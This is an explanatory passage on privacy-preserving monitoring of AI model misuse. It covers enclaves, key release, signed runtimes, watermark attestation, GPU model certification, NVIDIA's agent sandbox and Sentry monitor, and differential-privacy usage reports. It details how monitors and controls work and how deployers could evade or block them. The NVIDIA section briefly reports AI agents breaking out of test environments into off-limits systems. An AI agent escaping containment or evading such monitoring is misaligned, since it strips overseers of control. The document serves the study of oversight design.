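A count of flagged requests would often be too crude to reveal misuse. If the hospital's server answers 10,000 requests a day and the classifier wrongly flags one harmless request in 1,000, it produces about 300 false alarms a month. One serious case of misuse would raise the total to 301, and the developer would not notice. Reporting each flag separately would help if the serious case stood out by its category or severity. Otherwise, somebody would need to read the flagged text.

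The hospital's own staff could do this. Anthropic chose this approach for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, its new system for business customers of its hosted models. Many of the more than 100 customers it consulted said the reviewers had to be their own people. Strict rules often limit who may see legally privileged documents or drug-safety reports, for example, and these companies already have staff with the necessary clearance. Automated systems look for signs of serious misuse, such as work on cyber or biological weapons or the use of stolen credentials, and send their flags directly to the customer. Internal review works well against a dishonest employee or an intruder, but not when the organisation's management is behind the misuse.

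OpenAI's Private Safety Processing also gives the provider a limited signal without the content, except for images flagged as apparent child sexual abuse material. OpenAI keeps those images for manual review, even for customers whose data it otherwise does not retain, because US law requires it to report such material.

Gloria Z suggests that a second private AI system could read the flagged text and make the moderation decision under its own privacy rules. No one at the developer or the hospital would have to see the text, but a wrongly accused user would need a way to appeal. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds this kind of infrastructure, lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the challenges for privacy-preserving safeguards. Updates would be awkward on premises too, because each new version of the classifier has a new measurement,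 so the developer would have to approve the version and the hospital would have to restart the server with it.

The classifier also needs to store earlier prompts, because much misuse is visible only across many requests. A classifier running in the hospital's enclave would presumably store them encrypted on the hospital's disks. The hospital could not read them without the key, but it could delete them.

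The hospital could also stop the reports. NVIDIA notes that whoever operates the server can always turn it off or block its network connection. If the reports stopped arriving, the developer would not know whether the hospital had a technical fault or was hiding something, but it could refuse the next key until the hospital explained.

### Private inference services, where the provider runs the machine

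Several companies already use enclaves for the opposite purpose, to hide customers' prompts from the company that runs the model. In these private inference services, the customer's software checks the attestation of the provider's server, then sends an encrypted prompt that only the enclave can read.

Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* that OpenAI began testing such a service with a small group of business customers on 25 November 2026. Smaller companies such as Phala, NEAR AI and Venice already advertise their use of enclaves.

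| | Encrypted model on the deployer's hardware | Private inference service |
|---|---|---|
| Who operates the server | The deployer | The provider |
| Whom the enclave is meant to keep out | The deployer, who wants to use the weights | The provider, who could otherwise read the prompts |
| How the provider can stop a misuser | By refusing the next key | By closing the account at once |
| Who can block a misuse report | The deployer | The provider |

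A provider that can't read prompts can still see how many requests each account makes, unless the system also hides the accounts. Apple routes requests to its private AI cloud through relays run by two other companies, Fastly and Cloudflare. According to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, these companies would have to collude with Apple to identify the user behind a request. This protects privacy, but it also prevents Apple from linking one person's requests over several weeks.

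Private inference services have recently had security problems that would matter on premises too. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes a campaign in which the security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts and watched for anyone who used them. OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many AI providers, then disconnected three companies, apparently including Phala. It had been sending Phala 40 to 75 billion tokens a day, and after 11 November it sent none. Phala's breached server had been running in a developer mode that bypassed the enclave's protection. The attack also breached Phala's monitoring dashboard, which was outside the enclave.

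NEAR AI's enclave worked as intended, but the software inside it had a flaw. NEAR AI served its models with SGLang, an open-source program, and had not set a password for SGLang's administrative functions. Between 6 and 8 November, an attacker reached one of these functions through a second bug and ran malicious code. NVIDIA, which used SGLang in its own tests of confidential computing, lists vulnerable model-serving software among the threats that its architecture does not cover. A similar flaw in an on-premises enclave could expose the weights to the deployer, who controls the surrounding network and has plenty of time to try to exploit it.

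Before the attack, a company called teemoon had reviewed dozens of versions of NEAR AI's software. It noted as early as August that the administrative functions had no password, but it missed the two flaws that the attacker combined. Miller also describes a weakness in Venice's encryption that four volunteer reviews, including Miller's own, had overlooked. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software behind these services, by zkSecurity in 2025. If a developer put a misuse classifier inside an enclave, the developer and its customers would depend on audits like these.

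### How much speed the enclave costs

GPUs calculate almost as fast in confidential mode as they do normally. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) tested matrix multiplication, the main operation in a language model, on NVIDIA's B300 GPU and found a difference of about 0.2%. Most of the slowdown comes from moving data between the confidential virtual machine and the GPU. Software for serving models normally sends the next batch of data while the GPU is working on the previous one. In confidential mode, the encrypted transfers have to go one at a time, and the GPU may have to wait for them.

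A faster GPU can therefore lose a larger share of its speed. In a hypothetical case where a calculation takes 90 milliseconds and waiting for data adds 10, the server handles 10% fewer requests. A GPU three times as fast does the calculation in 30 milliseconds, but if the wait is still 10, the loss rises to 25%. *The Serialized Bridge* found a similar pattern in measurements with vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, with a loss of about 10% on an RTX Pro 6000 and 26% on the much faster B300.

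Better software can avoid most of the slowdown from confidential mode. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) ran the same jobs on a single server with and without confidential mode. Standard software lost 30% to 40% of its speed, but a well-configured system lost 1% to 3%. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) measured the older H100.

| Test | GPU | Loss of throughput |
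|---|---|---|
| *Confidential LLM Inference* | H100 | 4–8% |
| *The Serialized Bridge*, standard vLLM | RTX Pro 6000 | about 10% |
| *The Serialized Bridge*, standard vLLM | B300 | about 26% |
| Asad and Grunseid, standard software | B200 | 30–40% |
| Asad and Grunseid, well-configured software | B200 | 1–3% |
| NVIDIA, optimised SGLang | B300 | 1.0–7.5% |

NVIDIA advertises 98% of normal performance in confidential mode, but its own results vary with the workload. In its test of a version of Qwen3.5 with 397 billion parameters, the loss for prompts of 1,024 tokens was 2.0% with four simultaneous requests and 7.5% with 128. For prompts of 8,192 tokens, the loss never exceeded 3.6%. The test provides part of the large-scale demonstration that Tse and colleagues found missing, since a very large model ran in confidential mode at an acceptable speed, but NVIDIA didn't test the delivery and control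 of the keys.

Deployers that share one GPU among several models may notice a bigger delay. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites earlier work by Martínez Ibarra and colleagues in which swapping models took longer in confidential mode. A misuse classifier would add computing time that these figures do not include.

Speed is unlikely to determine whether a hospital with recent GPUs and a competent technical team uses an enclave. A careless deployer is more likely to install the standard software, lose a quarter of the server's capacity and conclude that the enclave isn't worth the trouble.

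### Weights that are already public

Key release cannot restrict anyone who already has an unencrypted copy of the weights. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) points out that enclaves protect the place where a commercial model runs, but that a working copy can leave it once the company starts distributing the model.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that the developer usually has unencrypted weights after training, and that an insecure backup of them can defeat the scheme. They suggest destroying the unencrypted weights after preparing the encrypted version or, for the most dangerous models, training inside an enclave from the start.

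The unencrypted weights of an open-weight model are already on the internet, so a fraudster would download those even if the developer also published an encrypted edition with a misuse classifier. A hospital might prefer the encrypted edition, though.

The same applies to models that a company builds by fine-tuning open weights, which is one of OPAQUE's intended uses. Key release can protect the fine-tuned version, including what the company's data added, but a deployer refused the key still has the original model and can fine-tune it again with other data.

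*Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* proposes building the restriction into the model itself, so that copied weights do not work properly without a secret key. The developer would still have to do this before release, and could not add it to copies people had already downloaded.

Key release therefore suits restricted weights, such as a proprietary model that a bank wants to run in its own building. Open-weight developers could also use it during a trial period before full release. For example, Z.AI gave vetted partners early access to GLM-5.3. A developer in that position could send partners encrypted weights and monitor how they used the model, but it would lose this control once it published the weights.

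Even if an encrypted model never leaks, a malicious deployer who cannot get the key may find an open-weight model that is good enough for fraud or propaganda. Controlling who gets the key can prevent misuse only to the extent that the encrypted model can do something harmful that public models cannot.

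## Runtimes, drivers and chips that accept only signed software or models

Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can no longer restrict access by withholding a decryption key, but a deployer still needs a machine that will run them. A signed runtime is meant to control what that machine runs. If every suitable machine ran only approved software, and that software reported misuse, having an unencrypted copy of the weights would not help anyone avoid the monitoring. Phones already restrict software in this way, but owners of most servers can run whatever software they choose.

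### How a device checks a signature

Suppose a developer releases a program that runs models and has a built-in misuse classifier. To sign the finished program, the developer hashes it and combines the hash with a private key that only the developer has. The developer ships the resulting signature with the program. Before starting the program, the device hashes the file and uses the matching public key, which is stored on the device, to check the signature against that hash. If someone has removed the classifier, the hash changes and the check fails. Nobody can make a new valid signature without the private key.

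An altered operating system could skip this check, so secure boot checks the operating system first, starting from the hardware. On a phone, the manufacturer permanently writes a small program and a public key (or a hash of the key) into the chip. That program checks the bootloader's signature, the bootloader checks the core of the operating system, and the operating system checks the applications.

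Secure boot checks each stage of software before starting it and stops if a check fails. A phone whose operating system fails the check typically shows a recovery screen, and a server's firmware rejects the bootloader and reports an error. Attestation hashes software in the same order, but each stage records the hash and starts the next stage regardless, and a remote verifier evaluates the record. Secure boot doesn't have to report to anyone outside the machine, so it also works without an internet connection.

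A signature stays valid after the developer has replaced the program, so a deployer could keep using a version from before the developer added reporting. Manufacturers can prevent this by having the device store a minimum version number that can only increase, or a list of versions it must reject. Someone still has to deliver each new number or list, and a bank that keeps its server offline could choose not to install it.

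### Checking a download versus blocking everything else

Developers can sign weights as well as programs. A large model consists of many files, so a signing tool hashes each file, lists the hashes in one document and signs that document. A hospital that downloads the model from a third-party website can then confirm that its copy is the one the developer released, and that nobody has planted a backdoor or removed the safeguards since. Careless deployers would benefit too if their download software ran the check automatically.

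This kind of signature protects the deployer, who can ignore it because the weights work just as well without it. A reporting component becomes compulsory only if the device blocks everything that lacks an approved signature. If the device checks the monitored runtime but lets the owner install other software, the owner could install vLLM and load the same weights.

### Who controls the checking key

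Apple writes its public key into the iPhone's chip, and the phone's owner can't replace it. Apple also reviews the apps, so in principle it could require every app that runs a language model to include a reporting component, and most owners would have no practical way to avoid it. Some Android manufacturers let owners unlock the bootloader, which usually erases the phone's data, and install another operating system.

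Server owners use secure boot to stop intruders from tampering with the operating system. An ordinary server usually arrives with public keys from Microsoft and its manufacturer, but the administrator can add or remove keys, or switch secure boot off. If a developer relied on a hospital's secure boot to keep monitoring software in place, the hospital could approve an altered version with its own key.

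The company that controls the signing key can still restrict what other people do. NVIDIA's *How to Govern Autonomous Agents in Enterprise AI Factories* describes workspaces in which a business runs its employees' AI agents (models that carry out tasks using software tools) under signed security policies and central logging. Employees can't rewrite these policies, though their employer can issue new ones.

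Devices with the same chip can give their owners different amounts of control. Apple, for example, puts its M-series chips in both iPads and Macs. An iPad starts only operating systems that Apple has signed, but a Mac's owner can allow others, and volunteers have got Linux running on several models. A server manufacturer could sell a machine as restricted as an iPad, but customers who want to run their own software would have little reason to buy it.

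### AttestLLM's periodic checks

*AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a way for a manufacturer to control which language model its devices run. The method is meant for manufacturers that sell devices with a built-in model, which a reseller might replace with an unauthorised one.

Before selling the device, the manufacturer slightly adjusts the model's weights to add a watermark. When a layer receives certain secret inputs, its outputs encode a pattern of bits specific to that device. The device stores the secret inputs and the decoding key in encrypted form, and only the enclave can decrypt them.

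The model runs outside the enclave, where it is faster. After every 100 tokens, the enclave requests a few layers chosen at random, copies them into its own memory and tries to decode the watermark. If any bit is wrong, the device resets. A hypervisor, a layer of software beneath the operating system, also monitors the memory that holds the model, so that nobody can present the approved model for the check and use another one between checks. If the enclave receives no layers in time, the hypervisor stops the model.

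Checking only a few layers saves time but leaves a chance of missing an alteration. For a model with *L* layers, of which someone has altered *t*, the chance that *r* checks of *k* layers each all miss the alteration is

P = [C(*L* − *t*, *k*) ÷ C(*L*, *k*)]ʳ

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers. If someone alters four of them and the enclave checks four at a time, a single check misses the change 61% of the time. A conversation of 1,000 tokens includes ten checks, and the chance that all ten miss it is about 0.7%.

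Zhang and colleagues tested six models from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Phi-4 families, with 1 to 15 billion parameters. They made a 4-bit and an 8-bit version of each by quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory. The device had an eight-core Arm processor of the kind used in phones, 16 gigabytes of memory and Android 13. All 12 watermarked versions passed the check and all 12 unmarked ones failed. The watermark changed the models' average accuracy on language tests by 0.15% or less.

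The checks cost far less than running the whole model inside the enclave, which on such a device has too little memory to hold it all at once:

| Average extra cost per token | 4-bit models | 8-bit models |
|---|---|---|
| Time, AttestLLM | 9.3% | 8.3% |
| Time, whole model in the enclave | 472.8% | 626.3% |
| Energy, AttestLLM | 7.3% | 7.0% |
| Energy, whole model in the enclave | 87.8% | 247.2% |

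AttestLLM protects the manufacturer's property and reputation. It doesn't examine prompts or answers, so someone could use the approved model for fraud and still pass every check. A manufacturer could presumably approve only a model that comes with a misuse classifier, but Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker has not compromised the operating system. That assumption is reasonable for a reseller handling a locked phone, but it would not hold for a deployer who can install a different operating system on its own server.

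### A proposal for GPUs that load only certified models

Some components of an ordinary server already restrict which software they run, much as a phone does. NVIDIA's recent GPUs accept only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, whoever owns the machine. An August 2026 forum post, *What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?*, proposes extending this control to AI models. A GPU would load a model's weights only if the model had a certificate showing that it met a safety standard. The author argues that GPUs are a good place to enforce safety because they are scarce and any very powerful open-weight model will need them.

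The author's comparison of these certificates to the ones websites use for encrypted connections is weaker than it looks. A website's certificate shows that the site controls its web address, which is easy to test, not that the site is honest. Also, the browser checks the certificate for the visitor, who wants the protection and can often click past the warning. A GPU would check models even though its owner didn't want it to.

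The post suggests adding the check to the next version of CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running general computations on its GPUs. But much of CUDA runs on the server's main processor, where the owner can keep an old version or try to alter a new one. NVIDIA has had trouble with a similar restriction before. In 2021 it released the RTX 3060, a graphics card designed to limit mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum to about half speed. Within weeks, NVIDIA accidentally released a test driver that removed the limit.

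One reply to the post recommends building the check into the chip instead, as Apple does. The reply calls this remote attestation, but attestation alone doesn't block anything, so the GPU would also need a rule against loading uncertified models. The reply also reports an expert's view that NVIDIA's version has probably not been tested much and may have a flaw that skilled attackers could find. Apple's version is many years old, and the reply notes that nobody has published a jailbreak for a recent iPhone running recent software.

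The author answered that they had built a proof of concept using AMD's confidential virtual machines because CUDA's source code is closed, and that the biggest open questions concern economic incentives and industry agreement rather than technology. This seems to underrate the technical problem of recognising a language model. A GPU receives arrays of numbers and instructions for multiplying them, and a weather forecast or a physics simulation can look much the same. Without a reliable way to tell them apart, blocking uncertified language models would mean requiring certificates for all software, which would affect every scientist and engineer who uses a GPU.

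### Fine-tuned and quantised copies

One paper acknowledges that nobody knows how to determine conclusively whether a model is safe, and suggests checking instead that the model is an unmodified original. A hash can do this exactly, but changing a single weight changes the hash. If 1,000 hospitals each fine-tuned the same model on their own records and stored it in both 8-bit and 4-bit versions, they would have 2,000 harmless files that match no certificate.

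In AttestLLM's tests, quantising or fine-tuning a watermarked model could make it fail the watermark check, as it would a hash check, even though most of the watermark's bits survived. When the researchers quantised a small Llama model to 4 bits after watermarking it, the enclave could still read 97% of the bits, but one layer in eight failed. That would have been enough to stop the model, so they had to repair the watermark after quantising. Fine-tuning the whole of a larger Llama model left 85% of the bits correct, and every layer failed. An unmarked version of that model matched 68% of the bits by chance.

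A certifier could accept partial matches, so that fine-tuned copies still counted as descendants of an approved model. But this would also admit copies that criminals had fine-tuned to remove the safeguards, while requiring an exact match would block the hospitals' copies as well as the criminals'. Someone would have to test each copy for safety to tell them apart. An automated audit of the kind described earlier could perhaps test that many copies, but it would catch only the dangers that its test questions reveal.

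A GPU could check the runtime instead of the model. If it accepted only signed runtimes that include a misuse classifier, hospitals could load any fine-tuned or quantised copy of a model without a certificate, and the classifier would also monitor copies run by criminals. This suits misuse monitoring better than certifying models, but it would still lock out people who write their own runtimes, including the volunteers who maintain much of the free software for open-weight models.

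### Older hardware, research and the choice of certifier

New rules for CUDA would not affect GPUs whose owners keep their existing software. The forum post responds that new GPUs usually need a recent version of CUDA, and that running a huge model on many older GPUs is inefficient and expensive. This is a fair argument about the very largest models, especially as they grow. It is less convincing for fraud and propaganda, because a single H100 running a small model can answer millions of prompts in a few months. Some models don't need a GPU at all. Zhang and colleagues ran a model with 15 billion parameters on a phone-class processor. Other companies also make AI chips, and a restriction that only NVIDIA adopted would give customers a reason to switch.

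Safety researchers routinely modify open-weight models, sometimes removing safeguards to find out how easily others could do it. The author worries that certification would block this work as well as harmless experiments by hobbyists. As a compromise, the post suggests requiring certificates only for models above a danger threshold, such as ASL-3, a level in Anthropic's safety policy. This would spare most hobbyists, but researchers who study the most dangerous models would still need an exemption, and the GPU would need a way to check that an uncertified file was below the threshold. Parameter count would be easy to measure, but it is a poor guide to danger because small models keep improving.

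The post does not specify who would issue the certificates. Developers know their own models best but have a commercial interest in approving them. NVIDIA could enforce its decisions directly but has no particular authority to judge whether a model is safe. A government agency would have more legitimacy in its own country, but according to the post, most of the strongest open-weight models come from China, while the model reviews it describes take place in the United States. Chinese developers might not submit to an American certifier, and American buyers might not trust a Chinese one. If each country had its own certifier, GPUs would need to accept certificates from several authorities, and a developer whose model was rejected by one could apply to another.

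Finally, the author doubts that NVIDIA would want to block open-weight models, since it profits when customers can run whatever they like. The mining limit shows that NVIDIA will sometimes restrict its products, but it did so then to keep cards available for gamers, and it sold other cards to miners. Blocking open-weight models would give customers less reason to buy its GPUs.

### NVIDIA's Open Agent Safety Platform

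On 28 September 2026, about a month after the forum post, NVIDIA launched a safety platform that the buyer controls. According to *NVIDIA Open Agent Safety Platform* (NVIDIA, 2026), it is a response to reports from several AI labs of agents that broke out of their test environments and reached systems that should have been off limits. The platform is meant to contain and monitor such agents while they work.

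The platform has two main parts. OpenShell is an open-source runtime on the server's main processor that keeps each agent in a sandbox, an isolated area with restricted access to files and networks. A separate program, the supervisor, checks every outgoing request against the operator's policy. According to NVIDIA's *Which AI agent sandbox logs every file access and network call* (2026), OpenShell logs each network request's destination, the program that made it and whether the policy allowed it. The software works with open or closed models, including on premises and on machines cut off from the internet, according to NVIDIA's *OpenShell*.

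The other part, Sentry, runs on the BlueField-4, a separate processor that handles a server's network traffic. *Inside NVIDIA Sentry* (NVIDIA, 2026) describes a design in which the BlueField-4 sits on the only path between the agents on a server and the model. Sentry can therefore inspect what the agents send to the model and receive from it, without relying on the agents' own account of what they did. It also checks the memory an agent runs in for signs of tampering and can cut off an agent within milliseconds.

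Sentry therefore monitors content as well as counts, and it should cover every agent on that server. But the results go to the business that runs the agents. Sentry keeps tamper-evident records on the BlueField-4 and can pass information to the business's security systems. Mascellino (2026), in *NVIDIA Launches Open Platform to Secure Autonomous AI Agents*, reports that Salesforce has connected OpenShell to Slack, its workplace messaging service, so that users can review agents' actions and approve or reject requests for more access. A model's developer would learn about an incident only if the business chose to share it.

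The deployer can switch Sentry off, but an agent can't, and an intruder who took over the server's main processor shouldn't be able to either. Mascellino describes Sentry as an optional layer, and anyone can modify OpenShell, which is open source, or use a different runtime. *How NVIDIA OpenShell Reference Architecture Secures and Governs AI Agent Workloads at Scale* (NVIDIA, 2026) describes a "policy prover" that checks whether an agent's permissions stay below a ceiling, but the organisation that runs the agent sets the ceiling.

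Control over the BlueField-4 matters more when the server is rented. NVIDIA says that cloud providers can run their own trusted software on it and use a separate network port to set policies for their tenants. A cloud company could probably use this setup to monitor a customer who controls everything on the main processor. A hospital or bank that runs the server on its own premises would normally administer both processors itself.

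The banks BBVA and Santander are exploring the expanded version that NVIDIA released in October, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *NVIDIA unveils security architecture that can stop AI agents crossing set boundaries*. A bank could use it to catch an agent reading customer files without permission, or an employee trying to give an agent more access than the policy allows. It might not catch an employee who asks a permitted agent to write a scam email, unless the bank also had a rule against that.

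## Reporting usage with differential privacy

NVIDIA's Sentry leaves the records with the deployer, and many deployers would probably share nothing with the developer if a report could expose a particular customer, employee or incident. Differential privacy would let the developer receive a total for thousands of deployers, with enough random noise added to hide what any one of them reported.

Removing names from the reports would not be enough to keep deployers anonymous. *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani, 2024) describes how a Massachusetts agency released state employees' health records in the mid-1990s with names and addresses removed. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, bought the voter list for the city of Cambridge for $20 and matched it against the records. Six people in Cambridge had Governor William Weld's date of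 birth, three of them were men, and only Weld lived in his postcode, so she could identify his medical record. A usage report that gave a deployer's sector, region and number of staff could identify a hospital in much the same way.

Exact totals can also reveal what a single deployer reported. Suppose ten deployers report misuse in March, a hospital joins the scheme in April, and the total rises to 11. Anyone who knows that nothing else changed can infer that the hospital reported misuse. Fioretto and colleagues argue that a method that always gives exact answers cannot protect privacy, so some randomness is essential.

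### The definition

Let *x* be a collection of reports, and let *x*′ be the same collection with one report added or removed. A method *M* that turns reports into a published result is differentially private if, for every set of possible results *E*,

Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *E*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*x*′) ∈ *E*] + δ

The privacy parameter ε (epsilon) limits how much one report can change the probability of any result. The limit is a factor of e^ε, where e is about 2.718, so a smaller ε gives more privacy. The factor is about 1.11 at ε = 0.1, 2.72 at ε = 1 and 148 at ε = 5. The other parameter, δ (delta), allows a small departure from this limit, and it can be zero for simple counting methods.

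The limit holds whatever else the reader of the result knows. Fioretto and colleagues also stress that nobody without the original data can weaken it by analysing the published result further.

To publish a count, *M* can add random noise drawn from the Laplace distribution, in which values near zero are most likely and large ones are rare. One yes-or-no report changes the count by at most one, and noise with a standard deviation (a measure of its typical size) of √2 ÷ ε is enough to hide that change.

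### Ten cases among 10,000 installations

Suppose 10,000 installations of a model each report once whether someone has misused it, and the true answer is yes at ten of them. The developer sets ε to 1 and must then decide where to add the noise.

In the local model of differential privacy, each installation randomises its own answer before sending it. *Local Differential Privacy* (2019) traces this idea to randomised response, a technique Stanley Warner invented for surveys with embarrassing questions. *Utility-Preserving Privacy Mechanisms for Counting Queries* (2019) gives the probability of sending the true answer as e^ε ÷ (*k* − 1 + e^ε), where *k* is the number of possible answers. For a yes-or-no question at ε = 1, each installation sends the true answer with probability 0.731 and the opposite answer with probability 0.269.

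On average, the developer receives a yes from about seven of the ten installations with misuse and from 2,687 of the 9,990 others. It knows how often the software reverses an answer, so it can correct for this:

estimate = (number of yeses − 0.269 × 10,000) ÷ (0.731 − 0.269)

The number of yeses varies by chance, with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.731 × 0.269), or about 44. Dividing by 0.462 increases this to about 96. The estimate is right on average, but it varies too much to reveal the ten cases. In any one month it could easily be 100 or −80, and it would be negative almost half the time.

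In the central model, every installation sends its true answer to a trusted aggregator, which counts the yeses and adds Laplace noise once. The noise has a standard deviation of only about 1.4, so the published total falls between 7 and 13 about 95% of the time. The developer can see that misuse is happening at roughly ten installations.

| | Local noise | Central noise |
|---|---|---|
| Who sees an installation's true answer | Only its deployer | The deployer and the aggregator |
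| Standard deviation, 10,000 installations | about 96 | about 1.4 |
| Standard deviation, 1 million installations | about 960 | about 1.4 |

*Clustering Algorithms for the Centralized and Local Models* (2017) gives the error of a local count as proportional to √*n* ÷ ε, where *n* is the number of participants (here, installations). The error therefore grows more slowly than *n*, and local noise can work well for common behaviour. If 3,000 of the 10,000 installations had not applied an update, an error of 96 would hardly matter, but serious misuse is likely to be much rarer than that.

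The example also assumes that every installation can recognise misuse perfectly. If the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of the innocent installations, it would add about 100 false cases to the ten real ones, and the number of false cases would vary by about ten from month to month. The classifier's mistakes would then be a much bigger problem than the privacy noise in the central model.

### Why the total cannot identify an offender

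Before the developer receives any reports, it might put the probability of misuse at a given installation at 10 in 10,000, or 0.1%. If *p* is this starting probability, the published result can raise it to at most

e^ε*p* ÷ (1 − *p* + e^ε*p*)

At ε = 1, this is about 0.27%. The same limit applies to the local reports, even though the developer can see which installations sent a yes. About 2,694 installations did, but only seven of those had any misuse, so an investigator who visited them all would find one real case in about every 370 visits.

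A larger ε would permit much stronger suspicion. At ε = 10, the result could raise the probability from 0.1% to as much as 96%. But it could reveal just as much about a hospital with a harmless secret, because the developer cannot choose a value of ε that exposes only deployers who misuse the model.

These reports can still show trends. If the central count rose from 10 to 60 in the week after someone published a new jailbreak, the developer would have good reason to improve its filter and warn every deployer, but it would not know which 60 installations to investigate.

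Breaking the total down wouldn't help much. Near, Darais and colleagues warn in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* that noise has a bigger effect on small groups. If the developer divided the 10,000 installations among 50 regions, the average region would have 0.2 cases, and the noise added to its count would have a standard deviation of 1.4. The developer could see the ten cases worldwide but not tell where they were.

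### An enclave as the aggregator

Central noise works much better in the example, but it requires an aggregator that receives every true answer, and deployers may not want the developer to have that role. They could instead split each report among several servers whose operators promise not to pool their data, or send the reports to an enclave. *An Algorithmic Framework For Differentially Private Data Analysis on Trusted Processors* (2018) proposed the enclave approach. The software inside decrypts the reports, counts them, adds noise and releases only the result.

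As in a private inference service, the developer can own the machine, and the hospital's software checks the attestation before it sends anything.

Google already uses such a system for Recorder, an app that transcribes speech on its Pixel phones. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes how the system analyses some of the transcripts of users who have agreed to help improve the app. The phone first verifies that a key-management service is running open-source code in an enclave on Google's side. It then encrypts the transcript and attaches a policy that specifies which programs may process it, with what ε, and how many times.

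The key service gives the decryption key only to enclaves running those programs. Inside an enclave, a small model from Google's open-weight Gemma family assigns each transcript to a topic. The software then counts the topics and adds noise, and Google receives only the noisy totals. In the example that Lagzdin and Ramage published, ε was 1. Google's developers can change the question they ask the Gemma model at any time, because the noise protects users even from a question designed to single one of them out.

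A developer could use the same design to check whether a conversation looked like part of a fraud. But a hospital that must keep its patients' data on the premises might not be allowed to upload conversations, even in encrypted form. It would then have to run the classifier on its own server and upload only the yes-or-no result.

*Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that Google's system does not yet prevent side-channel leaks. Someone watching the machine might learn something from the length of the encrypted data or from the programs' timing or memory use.

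### Capping what one installation can contribute

An installation's yes-or-no answer can change the total by only one, but a count of alarms could change it by thousands, and the noise would have to be large enough to hide that change. Aggregators therefore cap each installation's contribution. With a cap of ten alarms and ε = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 14. The cap also means that an installation with 5,000 alarms adds no more to the total than one with ten.

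Cheu and colleagues explain that setting the cap on each contributor's figures too low distorts the total, while setting it too high adds unnecessary noise. Google's system sets its caps automatically from a random part of the data and aims for the 83rd percentile, so it cuts the figures of about one contributor in six. This is sensible for ordinary usage statistics, but in misuse monitoring it would remove much of the evidence about the heaviest misusers.

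### Protecting a message, an employee or an organisation

A value of ε means little until someone specifies the unit it protects, which could be one message, everything an employee sent, or everything an organisation did. O'Reilly's *Eyes on the Privacy Unit* describes the choice of unit as "at least as important" as the choice of ε.

Suppose the unit is a message and ε is 0.1. For an employee who sent 20 messages, the limit for all of them together is 20 × 0.1 = 2, which allows a factor of 7.4 instead of 1.11. For a hospital that sent 300,000 messages in a month, the limit is 30,000, which provides no protection.

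Protecting the whole hospital at ε = 1 would require adding enough noise to a message count to hide all 300,000 of its messages. The noise would have a standard deviation of about 424,000, which would barely affect a total of 3 billion messages from 10,000 such hospitals but would make a separate count for one hospital useless.

The choice of unit also determines whom the developer can investigate. Suppose the unit is an employee, and each hospital sends a noisy count of its employees whose requests raised an alarm. At ε = 1, the developer could learn that one hospital had about 40 such employees. It could not identify them, but it could ask the hospital to investigate. A willing deployer that mainly wants to protect its staff might accept this.

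An organisation that wants to keep its own activities secret probably would not. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) treats linking an identifiable organisation to a non-public activity as a privacy harm, and gives the example of a company's unannounced product plans.

Google's two accounts of Recorder describe the unit of privacy differently. Lagzdin and Ramage call the guarantee "user-level", but Cheu and colleagues say the system currently treats each upload as a separate unit. If one user uploaded five transcripts at ε = 1, the limit for that user would be ε = 5. Cheu and colleagues plan to let the system group uploads, for example by user and week.

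### How repeated reports use up privacy

The values of ε also add up when a deployer reports repeatedly, so twelve monthly reports at ε = 1 total ε = 12 for the year. In the worst case, those reports could raise the suspicion of one installation from 0.1% to more than 99%.

With local noise, an installation with continuing misuse that randomises its answer afresh each month will send about nine yeses in a year, compared with about three from one with no misuse. A developer that kept the answers could start to tell the two installations apart. The software could randomise once and repeat that answer every month, but then it would not report misuse that began later.

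The developer could instead spread a total of ε = 1 over the year. Each monthly report would have an ε of one-twelfth, and the standard deviation of the central count would rise from 1.4 to 17. That much noise would hide the ten cases in a single month. An annual report could still show them, but a fraud campaign might be over by then.

Somebody has to track how much of the limit, often called the privacy budget, remains. In Google's system, the key service stores this record alongside the decryption keys. An operator who restarted the service to erase the record would also erase the keys, and nobody could process the old uploads again.

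This prevents Google from reusing the same uploads indefinitely, but a monitoring scheme would collect new ones every month. The developer could give each deployer a new privacy budget each month, which would protect what happened in that month but not a pattern lasting all year. If it instead set one budget for the whole time the deployer took part, the reports would eventually have to stop or become too noisy to use.

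### False reports

Adding noise protects the privacy of deployers who answer honestly, but it does not stop deployers from lying. If all ten deployers in the example were behind the misuse and reported no, the central count would fall to about zero, and the aggregator would see nothing wrong. Attestation would not expose them if they kept the misuse on an unattested server. Lies are also harder to investigate because the privacy protection prevents the developer from seeing individual answers and comparing them with other evidence.

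Someone could also inflate the count, for example from 10 to 510 by registering 500 fake installations. Cheu and colleagues note that Google's system does not stop people from submitting fake inputs, although differential privacy prevents them from using those inputs to expose a real user. A developer could accept only one report per attested chip, which would make fake installations more expensive.

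When Anthropic gave outside researchers access to statistics about Claude conversations, it considered a similar risk that someone might plant conversations to make a topic look more common than it was. Anthropic judged this impractical, partly because it publishes the sampling period only after a study and samples randomly from a very large volume of traffic. A monthly misuse report would be easier to manipulate because every deployer would know the question and the date in advance.

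### Clio and the search for misuse

A yes-or-no report covers only questions that someone thought to ask. Anthropic built Clio (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), since renamed Anthropic Insights, to find patterns that nobody had anticipated. Claude summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. The system groups similar summaries into clusters, drops clusters with too few conversations or accounts, and has Claude describe each remaining one. Claude then checks the descriptions for private information.

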